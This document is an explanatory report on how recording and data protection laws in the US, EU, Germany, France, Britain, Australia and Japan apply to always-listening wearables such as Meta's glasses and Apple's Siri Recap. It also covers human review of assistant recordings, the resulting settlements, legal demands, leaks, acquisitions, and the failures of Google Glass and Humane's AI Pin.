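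Supporters argued that existing lights are easy to miss and easy to disable. Consumer Reports mentioned a woman who noticed partway through a bikini wax that the technician was wearing Meta's glasses. The technician told her they weren't recording, but she had no way to check.

TechNet's coalition objected that the definition of a wearable recording device would cover the headsets restaurant staff use to talk to each other. It also complained that the bill didn't define "operate", so a prosecutor might argue that a manufacturer operates every device it sells. The coalition thought people couldn't tell where the privacy rule applied, such as whether a patient who films a card game in a doctor's waiting room would commit a crime if another patient is sitting in the background. Legislators addressed some of these objections by limiting the companies' penalties to knowing violations.

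Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (Sataua, 2026) quotes his letter, in which he accepted that invasive uses of the technology "demand a legislative response". But he wrote that including smartwatches and other common devices could cause "significant confusion and unintended consequences". He added that California already bans recording confidential conversations without consent and recording people in places where they expect privacy. At the end of September, CalMatters still listed the legislature's consideration of the veto as pending.

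Newsom was right that the bill overlapped with existing law on changing rooms and doctors' offices, but the laws he cited punish secret recording and don't require a device to show that it is listening. His objection to including smartwatches is also hard to reconcile with Siri Recap, which has no indicator for people nearby. The June draft required an indicator that the device was "recording". The final version referred to "capturing activity", which would have made it harder for Apple to argue that its watch was exempt because it makes no recording.

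The barista would have gained only the indicator. He probably cannot expect privacy at a shop counter, so the wearer still would not have needed his consent.

### Pennsylvania, Louisiana and New York

Pennsylvania State Representative Joe Ciresi introduced House Bill 2603 in June. According to the Pennsylvania House's *Ciresi introduces bill requiring smart glasses to have visible indicator when recording*, it would require smart glasses to show visibly when they record video or sound. BGR's *New Law Would Require A Recording Light On All Smart Glasses* reported that it would also cover other wearable recording devices and make it illegal to disable the indicator. Sataua wrote in October that a House committee had advanced a bill that included such a requirement and would also forbid devices from identifying non-users by their biometric data. That bill still needs approval from the full legislature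 and the governor.

New York accepts one-party consent, but its courts forbid photography and audiotaping anywhere in a courthouse, including the hallways, without permission. The rule plainly covers a visitor filming with smart glasses, but its wording applies less clearly to a watch that summarizes speech without keeping the audio.

Louisiana has gone furthest, with a law that took effect on 1 August 2026. Anyone who uses "a wearable eyeglass recording device" to "video and record or transcribe" a conversation they are having must tell the other participants, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Notification of videoing and recording direct conversation*. The bill originally required consent from all parties, but legislators reduced this to a duty to give notice, according to Louisiana Illuminator's *Rise of ‘manfluencers’ leads Louisiana to propose update* (2026). Its sponsor, Representative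 Laurie Schlegel, was responding to men who use smart glasses to film and harass women.

The reference to transcription is new and useful because it stops a wearer from avoiding the duty by keeping text instead of sound. But lawyers elsewhere may use it to argue that older statutes don't cover transcription because they never mention it. It's also unclear whether "video and" applies to both of the verbs after it. If it does, glasses that only transcribe speech, with the camera off, are exempt.

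Louisiana's Act 965 does not cover watches, pendants or speakers. It also exempts conversations in the wearer's own home, and sound recordings or transcriptions made at her workplace or in her car. Friends and colleagues would encounter the devices most often in these places. A victim who sues must show actual damages, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 965 (HB 410)* (2026), which California does not require.

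If the customer in the café wore recording glasses in Louisiana, a state law would require her to tell the barista before filming and transcribing their chat if he could reasonably expect her not to record it. The law would not require her to notify the strangers at the next table, because it exempts background capture in public places and conversations the wearer takes no part in. The state's older surveillance statute still applies to those conversations.

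Since 1 August, a separate Louisiana law, Act 649, has required healthcare professionals to tell patients aloud before starting a recording that AI will transcribe, according to AGG's *Louisiana Requires Verbal Disclosure Before AI-Assisted Recording of Patient Encounters*. They don't need the patient's agreement. A patient can object before describing her symptoms, but the act lets the clinic decide what happens next.

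## Recording and data protection law elsewhere

American recording laws mostly depend on whether somebody recorded or intercepted a conversation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies more broadly, whenever software handles information about an identifiable person. It covers a written summary that mentions the barista's name and his café just as it covers a recording of his voice, so deleting the audio does not exempt a watch. Many European countries also have criminal laws against secret listening, and these still apply to a private wearer who may be exempt from the GDPR. The GDPR is usually the bigger concern for the device's maker.

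### The household exemption

The GDPR doesn't apply to what people do "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, anyone who kept friends' birthdays on a phone would need a legal justification for doing so. The EU's Court of Justice limited the exemption in *Ryneš* (2014), a case under an older directive with the same exemption.

After vandals repeatedly broke his windows, František Ryneš fixed a camera under the eaves of his house in the Czech Republic. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite, without sound, and recorded over old footage when its hard disk was full. The footage led to two suspects, one of whom challenged the filming. The Court ruled that using a camera that covers even part of a public space isn't purely personal, because the camera points outwards from its owner's private sphere. The filming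 could still be lawful, but Ryneš needed a justification, and the Court noted that protecting his home and family could be one.

Like that camera, an all-day watch runs continuously, overwrites its stored data and picks up whoever comes past. But it doesn't observe the same neighbours every day, and it keeps sound only briefly. Under the reasoning in *Ryneš*, a wearer who leaves Siri Recap running in a café probably loses the exemption, while one who takes notes at her own kitchen table probably keeps it. This is an inference, since the case concerned a fixed camera. If it is right, the GDPR would offer the least protection against the worst intrusion in Cox's test, the summary of his partner's therapy session at home.

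A 2018 judgment by the EU Court of Justice weakens Apple's comparison of a summary to notes jotted down after a conversation. Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland had written down details about the people they visited, without those people's knowledge, to help them remember for the next visit. The Court held that the household exemption didn't cover these notes because door-to-door preaching extends beyond the preacher's private sphere. Chatting with a barista is different from preaching, but the case shows that notes for one's own use aren't automatically exempt.

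The national regulators sit on the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which applied these rulings to glasses in October. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) treats sharing a video with one friend and translating speech in a private setting as exempt, but not posting the video publicly or any professional or political use. By the same logic, a wearer who follows Apple's example and schedules Siri Recap "only at work" would be responsible under the GDPR for what the watch does with her colleagues' words.

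Hamburg's data protection authority, which is responsible for Meta's services in Germany, takes a stricter view. *Smart Glasses and the GDPR* (Krempl, 2026) reports that the authority considers the exemption lost once a wearer films uninvolved people or allows Meta to train AI on the recordings. The law firm Noerr disagrees, arguing in *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces* that the exemption permits purely private use of camera technology that society has accepted. Noerr's argument is persuasive for a holiday snap with a stranger in the background, but all-day note-taking is closer to Ryneš's camera.

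### Who answers for a stranger's words

The exemption protects only the wearer. Companies that supply the means of processing data for private use remain subject to the GDPR, and most of its duties fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how the data is processed. The EDPB gives the example of a provider whose AI answers the wearer's question by analysing a picture from the glasses that includes other people. The example seems to extend easily to a company that summarises a stranger's words in its cloud.

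Apple could reply that it cannot read the notes, but that would not help it much. In the Finnish case, the Court held the religious community jointly responsible for its members' notes whether or not it had access to them. Apple's stronger argument is that it merely carries out the wearer's instructions, because the wearer decides when Siri Recap runs. But Apple designed the software that selects which conversations enter the notes.

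A controller needs a legal basis. Consent is one, but the barista can't consent to something he doesn't know about. The likeliest alternative is "legitimate interests", which has three parts:

- The controller or somebody else must have a genuine interest. Helping a wearer remember a conversation would probably qualify.
- The processing must be necessary for that interest. This is plausible for the wearer's chat with the barista, but she hardly needs notes on a conversation between strangers at the next table.
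- The interests of the people affected must not outweigh it. Leaving out speakers' names would help Apple here. The lack of any signal would count against it, because the test considers what those people could reasonably expect.

So Apple might well have a legal basis for summarising the first conversation but not the second, although this too is an inference. Summarising the therapy session would be harder to justify if the GDPR applied, because health information needs an additional justification beyond legitimate interests, usually explicit consent. Software can't predict before it starts listening whether a conversation will turn to somebody's illness.

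Training AI on what bystanders say is even harder to defend. The European Data Protection Board said legitimate interests would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for such training (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*). Hamburg's data protection authority also concluded that Meta will usually lack a legal basis for it, according to MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026).

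The rules may soon change in the companies' favour. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that the member states support explicitly recognising legitimate interests as a basis for AI training. Their text, which is not yet law, also drops the unconditional right to object that the European Commission had proposed, so a company could sometimes continue despite an objection.

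### Telling bystanders and answering their requests

Controllers must also tell people who is using their data and why. In December 2025, the Court of Justice held in a case about Stockholm ticket inspectors that body cameras collect data directly from the people they film. Controllers must therefore give those people the most important information immediately, for instance on a sign, and can provide the rest elsewhere. A wrist-worn microphone presumably also collects data directly from the people it records.

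In *Smart glasses*, Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, says it doesn't think a light is enough to meet this duty. A light cannot tell people which company is involved or what that company will do with the data. In a press release reposted by Europrivacy, EDPB chair Anu Talus suggested bright lights, sounds, notifications on bystanders' phones and distinctive designs. The EDPB also says that makers shouldn't rely on wearers to meet the makers' duties for them. If Apple is a controller, asking wearers to be considerate would therefore not be enough.

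People can also ask a controller for a copy of their data or demand that it erase the data, and the controller normally has a month to respond. If the barista somehow learned of the summary and wrote to Apple, the company would, by its own account, have no readable copy to send him or erase. The GDPR also excuses a controller from most such requests if it can't tell whose data it has, unless the person supplies details that show the data is theirs. The wearer has the summary, but if she is exempt, she doesn't have to answer him. The encryption that protects the barista from Apple could therefore leave him with nobody who is both able and obliged to delete what he said.

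Most bystanders would never try to use their data protection rights. CNIL's *Smart glasses* (2026), a compendium of the positions of the G7 countries' regulators, notes that people who don't know their data is being collected won't use those rights. It also notes that European and British rules require consent before anyone stores or reads information on a connected device, but that consent comes from the device's user, so it doesn't protect bystanders.

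### German law on the spoken word

Under Section 201 of Germany's Criminal Code, anyone who records another person's non-public speech without authority faces up to three years in prison, even if the speaker was talking to the person recording. Someone wearing a pendant that saves audio of her private conversations could therefore be prosecuted in Germany, but not in New York.

The offence, however, is making a recording on a sound carrier, and a written summary is not such a recording. A prosecutor would have to argue that a buffer holding a few seconds of speech counts as one. The section sets no minimum duration, which helps that argument, but German courts cannot extend a criminal statute beyond its wording. A watch that transcribes speech and discards the audio therefore probably avoids this part of section 201, although this is an inference from the text, not a court ruling on such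 a watch.

The section separately forbids using an eavesdropping device to listen to non-public speech that isn't meant for the listener. This offence doesn't cover the barista's remarks, because he was speaking to the wearer, but it could cover those of the strangers at the next table. The wearer would have a reasonable defence. German lawyers usually understand an eavesdropping device as one that makes speech directly audible beyond its normal range, whereas the watch delivers text some minutes later. People who talk loudly in a full café may also be treated as speaking in public. The defence would be weaker if the watch picked up a quiet conversation in another room.

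She must also have acted intentionally, but under German law, recognising the possibility and accepting it can be enough. After reading the summaries for a week, she would find that hard to deny, as in California. Prosecutors normally act only if the victim files a complaint, so a case is unlikely if the bystander never learns of the watch.

France's Penal Code comes closer to covering a watch that keeps only text. It punishes anyone who deliberately violates another person's privacy by capturing, recording or transmitting words spoken privately or in confidence, without the speaker's consent. Because the code lists capturing separately from recording, deleting the audio would presumably be a poor defence. The code presumes consent if people could see what was happening and could have objected but didn't, so wearers have a good reason to tell people about the watch.

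### Cayla and the ban on disguised devices

Germany also bans some devices outright, under section 8 of a data protection law for telecommunications and digital services, the TDDDG. The ban covers equipment that imitates another object or is disguised as an everyday item, if it is both particularly suited to and intended for listening to private speech or taking pictures unnoticed. Owning or selling such equipment is illegal. The statute refers to listening to speech rather than recording it, so a device can fall under the ban without storing any sound.

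In February 2017 the Federal Network Agency used an earlier version of this rule against My Friend Cayla, a doll that answered children's questions through a phone app and the internet. Its Bluetooth connection was unprotected, so a stranger nearby could connect to the doll and listen through it. The agency had Cayla taken off the market and told parents to destroy their dolls. It did not need to show that anybody had spied on a child. Later that year the agency banned children's watches that let parents listen in secretly from an app, after finding that some parents had listened to teachers during lessons.

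A device can therefore be banned even if it looks like an ordinary watch. But those children's watches sent live sound to someone elsewhere, while Siri Recap gives a summary to the wearer. Apple could also argue that people know its watches contain microphones, and that it intends the feature as a memory aid, not for spying. Those differences would probably keep Siri Recap from being banned, though this is again an inference, and the agency's treatment of Meta's glasses makes it less certain.

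The agency's decision on the glasses depends on whether people can clearly recognise the recording function. *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports that agency staff looked at several Ray-Ban Meta models from different distances and in different lighting. They concluded that a bystander up to five metres away could tell that a wearer was recording, so the agency saw no grounds for a ban. It did not release its documentation. Hamburg's authority also examined the glasses and found the recording light hard to recognise in many cases.

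Soares describes a survey by the campaign group HateAid in which 61 per cent of adults did not correctly recognise the LED as a recording signal. The agency's staff, by contrast, knew what the light was for, so their inspection shows that it is visible but not that a passer-by would understand it. On 12 August HateAid (2026) filed a criminal complaint under the TDDDG against the managers of Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retail chains, and demanded a sales ban on one Ray-Ban model. Siri Recap would do worse than the glasses on the agency's test because it has no outward signal.

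The industry wants regulators to distinguish between sensing, processing and storing. The German digital industry association Bitkom argues in its guide, *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), that an active sensor isn't necessarily recording. The distinction matters for section 201 but much less for the GDPR, which covers all three activities. In a survey Bitkom commissioned, 43 per cent of Germans aged 16 and over had used smart glasses or wanted to, but 76 per cent didn't want other people's glasses to record them.

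### European regulators since 2021

Regulators have questioned the indicator light on Meta's glasses since the first Ray-Ban model came out in September 2021. That month, the Irish and Italian authorities objected that the company, then called Facebook, had not shown them comprehensive field tests proving that the small LED gave people effective notice. Nicolaus reports that Meta later enlarged the LED and made other changes.

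For a while, regulators mostly addressed wearers. France's CNIL announced an action plan in June 2026 and advised people to tell those around them when the glasses are active and to stop recording as soon as they no longer need to. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* observed that the French authority and its Norwegian counterpart largely left the burden with citizens. The EDPB's October statement put much more of it on manufacturers and AI providers. It also mentions microphones that can pick up background conversations the wearer isn't part of, as happened in Cox's café. But the statement is preliminary and doesn't bind any company.

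Soares reports that the Dutch data protection authority examined six models and on 19 November advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use for now. It also urged venue owners to ban them. A week later, Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses and to stop Meta training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. They expect a ruling by 24 December. In Germany, the federation of consumer organisations sued Ray-Ban on 24 November, saying the company hadn't told buyers that using the glasses in public can breach privacy law.

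Five countries, including France and Germany, want a common EU position. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, agreed that the glasses need safeguards but said she was confident in the existing rules. Nearly all of this activity concerns cameras. The Dutch advice, for example, would not cover a watch or pendant that only listens.

### Britain, Australia and Japan

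Britain kept the GDPR's main rules and the household exemption after leaving the EU. In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), a county court judge in Oxford ruled against a man whose doorbell and security cameras had recorded his neighbour. The judge considered the audio a more serious problem than the video, because the microphones picked up sound from much farther away than he needed to deter burglars. A county court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a private person can be liable for a microphone that picks up too much. Britain has no general offence of secretly recording a face-to-face conversation.

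Its courts have stricter rules for their own buildings. In August 2026, HM Courts & Tribunals Service announced that staff in England and Wales would confiscate Meta's glasses from anyone entering. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Users who bring Meta glasses into courts or tribunals*, visitors may still bring smartphones, which can also record. The service is concerned that glasses can film without attracting attention. A note-taking watch is also inconspicuous, but the announcement was about glasses. An older law forbids using a sound recorder in court without permission, though it is unclear whether a watch that keeps only text would count as one.

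Australian surveillance devices acts vary by state, much as American recording laws do. In Victoria, people may record private conversations they take part in, although the act restricts what they do with the recording. New South Wales generally forbids such recording without the consent of the main participants. It makes an exception if one participant agrees and the recording isn't meant for passing on the conversation, or "a report" of it, to outsiders. A Siri Recap summary for the wearer's own memory might fit that exception, but one intended for her boss would not. Both states also forbid using a device to overhear other people's private conversations, so if a device took notes on a conversation at the next table, not keeping the audio would be a weak defence.

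Japan's regulator has addressed a similar claim about deletion in its guidance on advertising screens, which CNIL's compendium describes. The screens photograph passers-by, estimate their age or gender and choose an advertisement to match. Even if a screen deletes each picture immediately, its operator must specify that purpose and either notify people of it or publicise it. The guidance concerns faces, but applying the same reasoning to speech would require a watch's maker to disclose that the watch summarises speech, as well as that it deletes the audio.

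Apple won't offer Siri Recap and Live Rewind in the EU at first, so the features won't test European law straight away. They also won't be available in China, and Apple gives no reason on its support page for either exclusion. Both features require Siri AI, the new version of Apple's assistant, which will also be missing from iPhones and watches in the EU at first. Apple lists no such exclusion for Britain or Australia, where English-speaking wearers could be among the first outside the United States to use the features.

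## Who hears and keeps the speech after capture

Once speech or video leaves a device, it may reach contractors who check the assistant's work, engineers who train the next model, police with a warrant, thieves, or another company that buys the maker. Wearers have learned about some of these recipients only from newspapers, and bystanders have even fewer ways to find out. Europeans can ask a company for a copy of their data, but a bystander first has to know which company to ask.

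### The contractors who listened to Siri

Software often can't detect its own false activations, so companies pay people to check recordings. A reviewer who hears a zip and no "Hey Siri" can mark the activation as false, and engineers can use that label to improve the detector. Reducing false activations therefore requires people to listen to speech that was recorded by accident.

On 26 July 2019 the Guardian published a contractor's account of this work at Apple. According to *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Apple’s Motion to Dismiss* (2021), an early ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the lawsuit that followed, the contractors judged whether each activation was deliberate, whether Siri could have handled the request and whether it had responded appropriately. They sometimes heard doctors talking to patients, confidential business deals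 and people having sex. Apple Watches and HomePod speakers were especially prone to accidental activation.

Apple said that reviewers heard less than 1 per cent of daily requests, without the user's Apple ID, according to MacRumors' *Apple Facing Lawsuit for 'Unlawful and Intentional' Recording of Confidential Siri Requests*. Even a small share can add up over a year. A speaker that activates by mistake 0.6 times a day, the rate in the earlier illustration, makes about 219 accidental recordings a year. If reviewers heard a random 1 per cent of these, the chance that a stranger would hear at least one recording from a given household would be nearly 90 per cent. If they heard 0.1 per cent, the chance would be about 20 per cent.

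Apple told owners in its privacy policy that it could use their data to improve its services, but it gave them no way to opt out of the review. Their doctors and dinner guests had no policy to read. Apple suspended the reviews within days. According to Consumer Reports (2019), Apple planned to restart them but keep recordings for review only from customers who opted in. Apple employees would listen to the recordings, and the company would delete any made by accident. Deleting accidental recordings helps a guest more than the opt-in does, because the owner decides whether to opt in.

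The Belgian broadcaster VRT had reported on similar work at Google two weeks before the Guardian's article. A contractor gave its journalists more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings, and they judged 153 to be accidental. Google had removed the account names, but the journalists used addresses and other details in the clips to track down some of the speakers and play them their recordings. They could do this only because of the leak, and few people recorded by accident will ever be contacted this way.

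### Who got paid

iPhone owners sued Apple in August 2019 and asked for $5,000 per violation. Judge Jeffrey White dismissed their complaint in February 2021 because they had relied on the Guardian's article, whose figures on accidental activation were mainly about watches and speakers, and could not show that Apple had captured their own conversations. They needed to show that their own phones had accidentally recorded them in private and, for some claims, that a contractor had received the recordings. Part of an amended complaint survived that September.

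This reasoning disadvantages bystanders more than owners. An owner may at least notice her phone lighting up, but a guest who suspects that a speaker overheard him has no account to check. If the company has removed the names from its recordings, it may be unable to tell him whether he is in them.

Apple agreed to pay $95 million in the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), without admitting liability. It also promised to confirm that it had permanently deleted the individual Siri recordings it collected before October 2019. The plaintiffs had originally wanted to represent members of purchasers' households too, but the settlement covers only people who owned or bought a Siri device. Owners who stayed in the settlement gave up their spouses' claims as well as their own, although a spouse without a device received nothing. A court might not hold a spouse to a release that someone else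 accepted.

Judge White gave final approval to the $95 million settlement in the same court's *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025). To claim, owners had to swear that Siri had activated by accident during a private conversation. According to iDrop News' *Apple’s $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving*, they received about $8.02 per device, up to $40.10 for five, and the payouts totaled roughly two thirds of the fund. That would correspond to about 7.9 million devices.

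The Google Assistant case took a year longer. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Judge Beth Labson Freeman approved the deal on 13 October 2026, after about 1.49 million people had filed claims. Google denies wrongdoing. The plaintiffs' lawyers get about $22.7 million plus $1 million in costs, but nobody is paid until the court enters a final judgment.

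Google's settlement includes people who never bought a device. Under the court's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* (2026), it covers members of a user's household if Google Assistant recorded them after a misactivation or if Google disclosed their words to an outside reviewer. But the payment formula favours buyers. Buyers get four points per device, for up to three devices, while being recorded earns one point, so someone who bought three speakers gets twelve times as many points as a flatmate who was only recorded. Rijo gives expected payments of roughly $18 to $56 for buyers and $2 to $10 for the people recorded.

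The formula probably reflects the strength of the claims. In 2022 the court had let buyers sue as a group, but not users whom the Assistant had recorded by accident. Buyers can all point to a purchase, whereas each recorded person has to show what the device picked up and where. Neither settlement pays guests for being recorded by a host's speaker. Guests keep their right to sue, but it is of little use to those who don't know they were recorded.

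### Footage from Meta's glasses in Nairobi

On 27 February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published a report on reviewers who watched video as well, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses say they see users’ most intimate moments*. The reviewers worked in Nairobi for Sama, an outsourcing firm. Meta had hired Sama to label plants, vehicles and other everyday objects in footage from its glasses, to train its AI models to recognise them. More than 30 Sama employees talked to the reporters, according to ChannelNews' *Meta Employees Caught Viewing Intimate Footage Through Smart Glasses*.

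The workers described footage of people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. One thought that the people in it could not have known, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording". Workers also said that the software meant to blur faces and bank cards often failed, and that non-disclosure agreements kept them from speaking out, according to Outlook India's *Meta AI Glasses Showed Sensitive Bank Details, Naked People, Porn To Workers*. The report is hard to dismiss as one person's grievance because so many workers gave accounts. But nobody has published a count of such clips, so it is unclear how common they were.

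Some of the footage may have come from misactivations. UploadVR explained that, after an update, wearers could say "Hey Meta" and ask about whatever was in front of them, which makes the glasses capture an image. If the glasses wrongly detect the phrase, they may take a picture that nobody asked for. With Live AI, a continuous conversation feature available in the United States and Canada, they may send video clips.

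Reports differ on whether wearers had agreed to the review. Fortune (2026) wrote that the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. The Decoder found that Meta's privacy policy required active consent before the company stored voice recordings to improve its products. But the terms for the AI features let the assistant process speech, images and sometimes video automatically, which wearers couldn't turn off, and allowed Meta to share that data with third parties. Both accounts may be right if wearers agreed to "improve" a product without realising that a person in Nairobi could watch footage of their bedroom. Meta first responded that people may review interactions with its AI, but it did not directly address how intimate footage had reached the workers, Kanchwala (2026) reported. Britain's data protection regulator wrote to the company for answers.

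Owners of Meta's glasses sued the company in a California federal court in March. They allege that Meta advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to contractors who could view and label them, and that some workers saw identifiable faces despite Meta's attempts to anonymise the footage. On 31 August they added a class of bystanders to the suit. In *‘Feeding the beast’*, Hong (2026) quotes the new argument that even someone who noticed the glasses and agreed to be recorded could not have consented to inspection by "persons overseas", because Meta had not told bystanders about it. Meta replied, "We disagree with these allegations and will fight them."

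A brighter recording light would not answer this argument. The complaint, as quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims* (2026), goes further and alleges that "no bystanders anywhere" had any opportunity to consent. That claim is more plausible for strangers in the street than for a wearer's husband, who may own a pair of the glasses and have accepted the same terms.

Individual bystanders may face the difficulty that defeated the first complaint against Apple. They would need some reason to think that their own image had reached a reviewer, and the workers who saw it don't know their names and have signed agreements not to talk. Users at least know when they were wearing the glasses. More than 70 of them have also sued over intimate footage, according to MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026), which cites the Los Angeles Times.

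### Children's recordings and model training

A company can also keep recordings for years in case they prove useful for training. In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked Amazon to delete them. The commission alleged that even after such a request, Amazon sometimes deleted the audio but kept a written transcript. US law forbids companies from keeping young children's data longer than reasonably necessary.

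The commission pointed out that children speak differently from adults, which makes their recordings valuable for training speech recognition. Amazon paid $25 million and denied breaking the law. The settlement required it to delete the data of inactive child accounts and barred it from improving its products with recordings that customers had asked it to delete.

Parents knew that Alexa saved recordings and that they could delete them, but they didn't know a transcript might remain. A visiting child's parents had no account they could use to delete anything. The ban on later use matters because training is hard to reverse. A model doesn't usually store a recording as a file, so deleting the original file doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it.

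### Warrants and leaks

Police and courts can demand whatever a company has kept. In 2018 a New Hampshire judge ordered Amazon to hand over recordings from an Echo speaker in a house where somebody had killed two women. Such a recording could help convict a murderer or clear an innocent suspect, so deleting it doesn't always benefit people.

American investigators generally need a warrant for the content of stored communications, and a judge can forbid the company from telling its customer about the demand. Any notice goes to the account holder, so a visitor whose voice is on the recording will probably learn of the demand only if a prosecutor uses the recording in court.

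Courts can also suspend a company's deletion schedule. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including those that users had deleted. The obligation to keep new conversations lasted until late September. The case concerned typed chats, but a court could similarly order a pendant maker to keep transcripts that it normally deletes after a month.

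Recordings can leak without a hack. In 2018 a German customer asked Amazon for his data and received about 1,700 Alexa recordings of a stranger, which Amazon blamed on human error. The computer magazine *c't* identified the man and his female companion from the recordings. As in the VRT case, what people said was enough to identify them without an account name.

European law requires a company to tell the people affected if a breach puts them at high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, the company can make a public announcement instead, which might be a bystander's best chance of finding out. American states' breach laws mostly cover specific kinds of data, such as social security numbers and medical records, so if a transcript of two friends gossiping leaks, the company may not have to notify either of them.

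### When another company buys the maker

A pendant bought from a startup may be run by a much larger company a year later. Before Amazon bought Bee, Bee's policy was not to save audio or train AI on it, and to let customers delete their data at any time. It did keep transcripts and what the assistant had learned about each customer. Amazon has since restricted access so that only customers can see their own data, which may be an improvement. A friend whose words were in those transcripts had no say in the sale and no reason to hear about it.

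In December 2025, Meta announced its purchase of Limitless, which made a pendant that recorded and transcribed conversations. Limitless told customers that it would stop selling the pendant but support existing ones for at least another year, without a subscription fee. Customers had to accept new terms and a new privacy policy to keep using it. The company withdrew the service from the European Union, Britain and several other countries, and let customers export or delete their data.

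Customers had a real choice, although those who relied on the pendant as a memory aid may not have felt free to refuse. Their decision also applied to everyone they had recorded. Someone who had talked freely to a Limitless wearer in 2024 might have objected to Meta running the service, but only the wearer received the notice. Any copy the wearer exported stays on their computer regardless of what Meta deletes.

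A company that closes can delete its data, as Humane did with its customers' data in 2025. If it goes bankrupt, its creditors may prefer to sell the data. When a sale of personal information would break the company's privacy policy, American bankruptcy law lets a court approve it only after an independent ombudsman has been appointed. This rule protects details that customers provide to get a product, such as names and addresses, but it probably doesn't cover what their friends said near the microphone.

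### Designs that keep other people out

Makers can prevent much of this by holding less. With fully local processing, the speech never leaves the wearer's own devices. With end-to-end encryption, the company may store the data, but only the wearer's devices have the keys. Short retention means deleting data soon after use. Each measure blocks different routes to the speech:

| Route | Local processing | End-to-end encryption | Short retention |
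|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Blocked | Blocked for stored copies | Possible until deletion |
| Model training | Blocked | Blocked for stored copies | Possible until deletion, with lasting effects on the model |
| Legal demand to the maker | Nothing to hand over | Only unreadable data | Only recent data |
| Breach at the maker | Nothing to steal | Only unreadable data | Only recent data |
| Sale of the maker | Nothing to transfer | Only unreadable data | Only recent data |

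Encryption protects only stored copies, because servers have to decrypt text to summarise it. Apple therefore combines all three measures, but none of them helps if somebody gets the notes from the wearer or from her unlocked phone.

The maker can also withdraw a protection. Until 28 March 2025, American owners of three Echo models could choose a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". The speaker then transcribed commands on the device and sent Amazon only the text, so no reviewer at Amazon could hear anyone's voice. Amazon removed the setting and told customers that its new generative AI features relied on the processing power of its cloud. It said that fewer than 0.03 per cent of customers had used the setting.

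Amazon switched those customers to a setting under which it receives the audio but deletes it after processing. That still prevents a years-long archive, but customers now have to trust Amazon to delete recordings it previously never received. Amazon emailed the owners about the change, but nobody had to tell their visitors that Amazon would now receive their voices too.

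## Why earlier wearable assistants failed

Makers can shut down a whole device as well as remove its privacy settings. In February 2025 the startup Humane gave owners of its AI Pin ten days' notice that the device would stop working. Privacy was a large part of Google Glass's trouble, and people often blame it for the failure of the early wearable assistants in general. But the AI Pin started listening only when its wearer touched it, and it lasted only half as long as Glass.

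### Google Glass

Google delivered the first Glass headsets in April 2013, at $1,500 each, to developers and other volunteers it called Explorers. It opened sales to the American public in May 2014. A thin frame held a camera, a microphone and a small display above the right eye. Glass provided directions, messages and search results at a glance, but a phone could too, and filming drained the battery quickly.

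Some people objected to Google Glass before they had met anyone wearing it. The 5 Point Cafe, a Seattle bar, banned the device in March 2013, a month before the first deliveries. The Alamo Drafthouse cinema chain banned it in 2014. "Glasshole" became such a common insult that Google used the word when it advised Explorers, its early users, not to be "creepy or rude". In January 2014, federal agents questioned a man who had worn Glass to an Ohio cinema, because staff suspected him of pirating the film. His pair had prescription lenses, and he said the device was off.

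When Denning and colleagues interviewed café customers in the same city in 2013, more were indifferent to a Glass-like device than disliked it. Glass also had problems unrelated to bystanders. In November 2014, nine of 16 Glass app makers told Reuters they had stopped or abandoned their projects, mostly because of the device's limits or a lack of customers. That doesn't explain the lack of customers. Some people may have found Glass useless, and others may have been embarrassed to wear it.

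Google ended consumer sales of Glass in January 2015, then sold versions for businesses from 2017 until March 2023, so the basic design was useful to some customers. Factory and warehouse workers could read instructions while using both hands, their colleagues knew what the headset was, and the employer set the rules. Because the move to workplaces made Glass both more useful and more acceptable, it doesn't show which had mattered more to consumers.

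Security flaws played little part in the failure of Google Glass. In 2013 the firm Lookout found that a malicious QR code in a photograph could connect Glass to an attacker's network, but Google fixed the flaw before Lookout published it. Owners also kept some use of their headsets for years. Google's last update for the consumer version, in December 2019, let them keep pairing the headset with a phone after Google's services stopped supporting it.

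### Humane's AI Pin

The AI Pin went on sale in April 2024 for $699 plus $24 a month, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It clipped to the wearer's chest, answered questions aloud and projected text onto the palm with a laser. Its maker, Humane, hoped it would replace much of what people do on a phone. In Humane's launch video, the pin had wrongly named Australia and East Timor as places to see the next total solar eclipse, which was due to cross North America.

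Reviewers complained that answers were slow and often wrong, and that the pin got hot enough to shut itself down. Notebookcheck also reported that most advertised features were missing or didn't work properly, and that the battery ran out far too soon.

Humane had hoped to sell 100,000 AI Pins in the first year, but by August 2024 it had sold about 10,000 and taken back 3,000, according to Engadget's *People are returning Humane AI Pins*. Between May and August, customers returned more pins than they bought. Gruber (2024) quotes The Verge's original report that Humane couldn't refurbish and resell returned pins because of a T-Mobile restriction. Humane therefore lost the device as well as the sale when a customer returned a pin.

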